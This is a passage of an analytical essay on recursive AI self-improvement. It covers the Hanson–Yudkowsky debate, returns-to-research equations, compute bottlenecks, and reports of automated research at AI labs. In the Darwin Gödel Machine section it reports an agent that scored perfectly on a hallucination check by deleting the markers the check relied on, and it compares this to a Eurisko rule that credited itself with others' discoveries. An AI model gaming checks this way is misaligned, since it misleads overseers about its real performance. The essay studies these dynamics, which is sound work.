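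But Eurisko stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought that it made its changes either blindly or by following simple rules, without the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options. In his view, each improvement therefore led to too few others, however deep the changes went. Lenat concluded that the program simply knew too little. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a machine had enough to learn by reading. Hanson found Lenat's diagnosis plausible, and it would make a sudden takeoff from a better design less likely. Four decades of Cyc did not produce a machine with human-level understanding. Later language models learned from vast amounts of ordinary text instead, which suggests that Lenat was right about the need for knowledge but that writing it down by hand was the wrong way to supply it.

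Most of what people know about Eurisko comes from Lenat himself, because the program's part in the public tournaments was not visible to others. He ran it overnight and removed poor results by hand in the mornings. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) credited himself with about 60% of the win and the program with about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. If that is right, it is hard to know how much of the improvement was Eurisko's own.

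Outside checks were rare. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credited Lenat for returning to AM's problems, since AI researchers usually dropped a project after a few examples. Haase also rebuilt Eurisko at MIT as a program called Cyrano, which got from definitions of set operations to the concept of number. This repeated the kind of discovery AM had made but did not confirm how well Eurisko improved its own heuristics. Lenat never released Eurisko's code, and versions of it were found in a Stanford archive only after he died in 2023.

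### Few cases, chosen by both sides

Yudkowsky complained in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the set of past events that supports its forecast. Hanson's set consisted of jumps in the growth rate, so it included farming and industry. Yudkowsky looked for changes in how a search works, which made the first replicator his main case and farming and industry minor ones. Hanson added Engelbart and Yudkowsky added Eurisko, and both men already knew how every case had ended.

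Hanson's claim that the advantage shrank over time rests on only four transitions. If their order were random, the advantage would shrink every time with a probability of 1 in 24. That would be modest evidence of a trend if he had used one measure throughout, but he used metabolism for one transition and ancestry for the others. Hanson himself was not very confident in such patterns, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the related series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

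These cases are useful mainly as counterexamples. Industry had strong feedback, but no single firm came to dominate, so feedback alone does not guarantee a single winner. Humans far surpassed their closest relatives, so competitors that start out similar may not stay that way. None of the cases involved a system that could do most of the work of improving itself while competing with others of its kind, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such a system would dominate.

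Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that signs of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) reports about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect of a primate brain that size. This counts somewhat against a special human design. But our brains are about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and size alone could have taken them past a threshold.

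## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

In the two-competitor model, the leader pulls away if it keeps its gains and the feedback exponent p is above 1. Economists who study innovation have an equation that can be used to calculate p for an AI that does its own research.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI software it becomes

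dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β).

A is software capability, most simply measured as how much useful work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

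The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of S^λ/A^β. If β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size, the growth rate of capability halves each time capability quadruples. When people do the research and β is above zero, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

Now suppose that AI takes over all the research while the hardware stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

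dA/dt = a·A^(1+λ−β),

where a depends on the amount of hardware. The feedback exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, the returns to research, r = λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. When capability doubles, having more AI researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52, while ideas being harder to find divides it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Growth is then about 7% faster, so the next doubling takes 93% as long as the last. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before because the added difficulty outweighs the extra researchers.

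Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a simpler model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second lasts 1.5 months and all later ones happen within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before and slows down if it needs more.

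The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last if λ is 1, and 76% as long if λ is 0.6. Progress that is slowing down can still be fast by ordinary standards. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in its first ten months.

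### Earlier arguments about returns

Good's 1965 argument covers only one of the two forces, the rise in research effort once machines design better machines. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not ask how much harder each new design would be than the last, which β measures.

The philosopher David Chalmers came closer with his proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes in his 2013 paper. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If that is true and each generation takes the same time to build, growth is exponential, so p is 1. Faster growth requires shorter generations or more than proportional returns.

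Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, included both forces in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he described the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given effort. If one measures intelligence by the number of times A has doubled, the research equation has the same form, with S^λ as optimisation power and A^β as recalcitrance. Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow quickly once the system did most of the work of improving itself. Growth would then accelerate only if optimisation power rose faster than recalcitrance. He discussed recalcitrance case by case and did not estimate an exponent for it.

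Yudkowsky thought the key question was how much an AI gains by reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and set out three possible answers. In the first, an AI needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work w brings a gain of only log(w). Reinvesting that gain achieves almost nothing. If w is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908, and adding it to the original work raises the gain to 6.915, where it stays. In this world, millions of copies of a mind like the mathematician John von Neumann's would together achieve little more than one copy.

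The second answer is that returns are just large enough to sustain steady growth, as they seem to have been in the world economy. The third is an explosion, which Yudkowsky argued for from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each step in intelligence had been far harder than the last. This is some evidence against a very high β for brains, but Yudkowsky called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Improvements that are hard to reach by natural selection may also be easy for engineers, and vice versa.

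He labelled the three answers by k, the multiplication factor from his nuclear pile example. The label is slightly misleading, because any constant k above 1 gives exponential growth (a p of 1), even in a bomb, where k is about 2.3, whereas an r above 1 means the growth rate itself keeps rising.

### Does a loop have to fizzle or explode?

Growth can be nearly steady, but exactly steady growth needs exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a loop should either flatline or blow up rests on this requirement. In the research equation, the requirement is β = λ, and nothing obvious would make these two unrelated quantities equal. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and forty make it about a trillion times better.

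| p | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone | Time for forty doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75 months | 23 months | over 200,000 years |
| 0.8 | 20 months | 3.5 months | 143 years |
| 0.9 | 14 months | 1.9 months | 17 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 1 month | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 7.5 months | 16 days | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 5.8 months | 9 days | 7.7 months |
| 1.5 | 3.3 months | 1.3 days | 3.4 months |

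With an exponent of either 0.9 or 1.1, the first ten doublings make software a thousand times better in roughly a year, and someone living through them might have trouble telling which exponent applied. Forty doublings take 17 years with an exponent of 0.9 and 14 months with an exponent of 1.1.

The range of p that gives near-steady growth narrows as the room for improvement grows. For the growth rate to change by no more than a factor of two over n doublings, p has to be within 1/n of 1, which is between 0.9 and 1.1 for ten doublings and between 0.975 and 1.025 for forty. Yudkowsky expected minds to have enormous room to improve, and on that assumption he was right that near-steady growth needs a coincidence. If software runs out of large improvements after a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, near-steady growth doesn't need much of a coincidence.

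A commenter in *hard takeoff*, a LessWrong discussion, asked how Yudkowsky could call the middle path unlikely while also holding that no equation could predict the path of a hard takeoff. One can reply that a person who has no idea where p lies should doubt that it lies in any particular narrow band. This reply works only for someone with no idea, though, and most published estimates of r are not very far from 1.

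A more serious problem with the argument is that something other than the returns may determine the pace. When another commenter suggested in 2008 that negative feedback might hold growth back, Yudkowsky asked for a plausible mechanism that an AI could not remove. The philosopher Toby Ord offers a candidate in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls it generation time, meaning how long one cycle of self-improvement takes, for example designing a new model, training it and setting it to work on the next.

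In the research equation, every gain feeds back instantly, which is why its solutions can become infinite in finite time. If each round of self-improvement takes at least a week, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but Ord proves that it cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

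Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can keep getting shorter. An AI can rewrite the program that manages its prompts and tools in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Training a leading model takes months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut its length to a third and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. Ord accepts that this would work for a while, but expects training time to reach a minimum.

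Once generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential if each round improves the system by the same percentage. On the path that Ord considers plausible, growth speeds up as AI replaces human researchers, then settles at a much faster exponential rate, and finally levels off. The middle phase shows that steady growth can occur without a coincidental balance between λ and β. It does require the percentage gain per round to hold up, which isn't guaranteed either. Steady growth can also be fast. A system that improves by half every week becomes more than a billion times better in a year.

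Eth and Davidson also mention a political mechanism. People might slow AI research when it seems too fast and relax the rules when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the Covid pandemic. That could keep growth near a constant rate even if the underlying returns alone would not.

### Estimates of r

Although r matters most once AI does the research, one can estimate it from research done by people. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is software's growth rate divided by that of research effort. This follows because software's growth rate, S^λ/A^β, stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A.

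In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues collected the best-known evidence of diminishing returns to research. They found that each researcher contributes less growth than in the past in computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. By the time of the study, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

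The finding that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is above zero, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. For chips, research effort rose by about 7% a year while density grew by about 35%, which makes r about 5. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3, so r is only about a third if λ is 1. Since r can be far above the threshold, as for chips, or far below it, as for the economy, even when ideas are getting harder to find, AI software needs its own estimate.

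Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software, as Eth and Davidson report them, were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. The estimate for image recognition had a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, so it is off if the average researcher became better or worse over the period.

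Eth and Davidson's own best guess was 1 to 4. The top of that range depends heavily on their judgement that Epoch's figures, which mostly measure training efficiency, might omit up to a factor of two from later refinements such as better prompting, and perhaps another factor of two from new abilities that no efficiency measure captures. They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the period covered by the data but would not grow in their scenario. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" if AI automated all AI research, but that nobody could be confident either way.

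In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures depend on r and on guesses about how much automation would initially speed up research and how far software is from its physical limits. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Parker Whitfill gave estimates for language models and computer vision.

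Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared most of these figures and added a new one.

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
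| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 on fixed hardware |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of the six ranges is entirely above 1, and none is entirely below it. Several of the estimates use the same records of progress in computer vision, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Tadepalli also questioned the equation behind them. If research effort is a single quantity, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli found this implausible and divided research into many interdependent tasks. AI can then improve by learning to do more of the tasks or by doing more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does. An explosion requires both. If AI only becomes more efficient, the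 tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more of them.

Each kind of improvement has its own r, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli estimated r at 3.45 for the range of tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on how long a task can be before models fail at it half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. For efficiency, the estimate was 1.07, as in the table. That is the growth in efficiency, about 2.5 times a year, divided by the growth in research staff, about 2.4 times a year.

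When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the draws only reflect how widely the published figures differ, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figures differ most on how fast efficiency improves, ranging from about 9% a year to more than threefold. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

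### The compute bottleneck

All these estimates share a weakness. AI research needs computing power as well as researchers, and the data come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of computing power that could each become a bottleneck: running the AI researchers, carrying out their experiments and training the next model. The research equation with S proportional to A covers only the first. Tadepalli also leaves out experiments, but names them as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

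Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a production function. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the number of researchers, human or AI. Effective research effort is then

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of experiments, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. When σ = 0, they can't, and effort depends on whichever input is scarcer. When σ = 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ·L^(1−γ).

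Suppose K, L and F all start at 1, the two inputs have equal weight, and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 35 | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ·(1−γ) has to exceed β, so with equal weights r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no number of AI researchers can raise, so growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number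 of human researchers could then have produced an explosion too.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. During that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by greatly increasing computing power per employee, that suggests they could use computing power in place of researchers. On this approach, σ was estimated at 2.58, which makes an explosion possible.

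They then tried a second version, based on the idea that useful experiments may have to grow with the leading models. Researchers would then need a certain number of experiments near the size of the leading model, rather than a certain amount of computing power. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. This version gave an estimate of σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

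Data from the same companies and years thus lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research as on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. I would put little weight on either number, but the choice between the two versions is the right thing to argue about.

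Eth and Davidson had already answered the objection. They expect experiments to need less computing power as algorithms improve, so that a laptop might one day train a model the size of GPT-3. They also expect abundant AI researchers to choose experiments better, find errors before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can replace large ones too. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

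The second version of the model allows for some of this. If researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but this gain happens only once and the ceiling remains. The ceiling goes away only if the required size keeps shrinking as software improves. In the extreme case where σ = 0, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress accelerates only if each doubling of software capability lets researchers learn as much as before from experiments about 1.8 times smaller. Training GPT-3 with less compute helps only if researchers can still learn something about the newest models from models of that size.

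Hans Gundlach and colleagues provide opposing evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the scale of leading models. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. That leaves a factor of only about 2.6 that researchers would have gained at any scale. Dividing that slower growth by Tadepalli's figure for research staff gives an r of about 0.1.

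This is probably too pessimistic for an AI working on fixed hardware. The hardware would already be large, so the scale-dependent improvements found so far would keep their value, and the AI could look for new ones suited to that size. Human researchers had little reason to look for improvements suited to one size while their computing power grew every year. The result still supports lowering the estimate for fixed hardware, as Eth and Davidson did, and perhaps by more than they did.

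Research effort can grow a great deal even under a firm ceiling. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling in the table is 512 times the starting level, so research could speed up for a long time before reaching it. Progress could also be hard to manage without accelerating indefinitely. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

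## How strong the feedback is in AI laboratories today

The estimates of r in the last section apply to a future in which AI does all the research. People still direct that research today, so we cannot judge the loop's current strength from r alone. Yudkowsky's question about Intel, applied to an AI company, fits the present better. How much would the rate of AI progress change if the company's researchers had to go back to last year's models, or received next year's models early?

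No company has published a measure of how strong this feedback is. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of the work their models do and how quickly the models finish particular tasks. Overall AI progress can speed up far less than one would infer from either figure, although people often treat these figures as measures of that speedup.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which eight go on writing code and two on deciding what to try. If an AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes two weeks, so it is at most five times faster. If the AI writes the code four times as fast as people did, the project takes four weeks and is 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

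1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 4 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 100 |

Companies rarely report the f in this formula, which is the share of total work time that used to go to the tasks AI now does. It is different from the share of code that AI writes. For example, if engineers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, an AI that writes all of it instantly makes them only about 1.4 times as productive.

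The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they do more of the tasks that have become faster, and a laboratory may reorganise its research to need less of the work that is still slow. The upper limits in the table therefore apply to the old mix of work, and a laboratory that changes its mix might exceed them.

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much extra speed each new improvement brings, so even a large overall speed-up doesn't show that the loop is strong. A company might work five times as fast with AI as without it, but only 5.1 times as fast after the next model arrives.

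### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. The figure may be slightly too low, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

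The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

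Programmers have badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. In a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, also notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys that ask people to estimate this effect.

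More objective figures exist for single tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of real training.

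Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next in a research session. It selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen poorly, and showed the models only what had happened up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5's was better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so such advice speeds up research only if someone can tell when to take it.

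In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records such as Slack messages and rated its research work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that the AI did at least large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at AL5.

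So Claude can "lead" a task that a person chose. The 26% is also a share of work, not a speed-up. If that work had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The work at AL3 could add much more, but Anthropic's index doesn't show how much faster any of it has become.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This measures running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work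 OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

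Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because staff now produce code faster than people can review it. Claude also reviews every proposed change. According to a retrospective test, these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". It expects that people would spend most of their time on the few percent of the work that sets the direction, and that each person would steer far more work. Amdahl's law supports a large acceleration but not a compounding one. If people keep doing 5% of the original work and get no faster at it, research can become at most 20 times as fast. It can speed up further only if that 5% also shrinks.

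### Research questions without an automatic score

How much of AI research remains with people depends on whether AI can do the parts that no test can score automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access, but could not look up the answer because it was unpublished. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

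Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including large literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. They started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and never started again from scratch. When other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders, the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

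Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the result was specific to one model or its software. GPT-5.6 Sol found better data but otherwise failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But the agents did not get stuck in engineering errors they could not resolve, even though nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected before the experiment that they would. Newer models have since overtaken both models tested, so the study is better evidence of which parts of research are hard for AI than of what the best system can do now.

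Kirgis and colleagues disagree with Anthropic mostly about how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Anthropic thinks that AI rarely advances through great insights and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they do not know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. If little of it does, agents could fail every test of such research and still speed up progress a great deal.

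In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and scored them by how much of the performance gap between the two models they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The method that scored well on this small version of the problem did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

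### Two programs that improve their own machinery

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both from 2025, are closer to what Yudkowsky called recursion than a coding assistant is. Both depend on an automatic score, and their gains are easier to measure than a coding assistant's.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), improves computer programs. A person supplies a working program and a function that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Its discoveries include a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

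AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. It rewrote a piece of code used in that training and made the piece 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the code had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and noted that each round of this feedback takes months. The Gemini models stayed fixed while AlphaEvolve searched, and people chose the problems and the scoring functions.

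The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and has that agent rewrite its own software. It then gives the new agent a programming test and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

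Most of the useful changes were practical, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. It improved more slowly and reached a lower final score, which is direct evidence that the modified agents had become better at improving agents. Nobody made this comparison for Engelbart's team or for Eurisko.

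But the language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing which agents to develop further never changed. Better tools can get more out of a fixed model only up to a point, much as the self-optimising compiler could gain only so much by rerunning itself. When Zhang and colleagues scored agents on not making up the results of their tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. This resembles the Eurisko rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

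An agent's software is harder to improve when the agent's work can't be scored reliably. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to fix the software around their research agents. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and his coauthors, uses a model that separates the narrow abilities that help optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A loop that runs only through the narrow abilities can accelerate while the broad ones hardly change. A laboratory in that position would keep improving its scores on tasks like Anthropic's training code but improve much less on other tasks.

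### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and his coauthors also quantify the loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The calculation assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r about 1. For this growth to sustain itself, each tripling of efficiency would have to triple research effort. A tripling of efficiency would also raise a model's score by about 7 points, so each point would have to add about 15% to research effort, compounded continuously.

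The gain so far seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's researchers say AI now makes them four times as productive. If they are right, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%, and tripling efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3.

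A loop below the threshold can still amplify gains. At 9% a point, each 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on. The total is about 2.3%, calculated in the same way as the compiler's ceiling. The table shows the same calculation for other productivity gains, including the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey.

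| Productivity gain from AI over the 16 points | Gain per point | Further improvement from each 1% | Long-run growth compared with no loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14% | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28% | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56% | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01% | keeps accelerating |

The last column assumes that the number of researchers and the amount of computing power keep growing steadily. Cunningham and his coauthors did not calculate that column, but it follows from their formula.

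The conclusion that the loop is still below the threshold is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because 9% is an average over the whole period. If AI made no difference to productivity during the first 8 points and the entire fourfold gain came with the last 8, the recent return would be about 17% a point, which is over the threshold. The authors think the return is rising, so a recent return above the threshold is a serious possibility. However, they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the staff who reported it were rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

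The value of r could also be wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means that total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, and software efficiency is not, then r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

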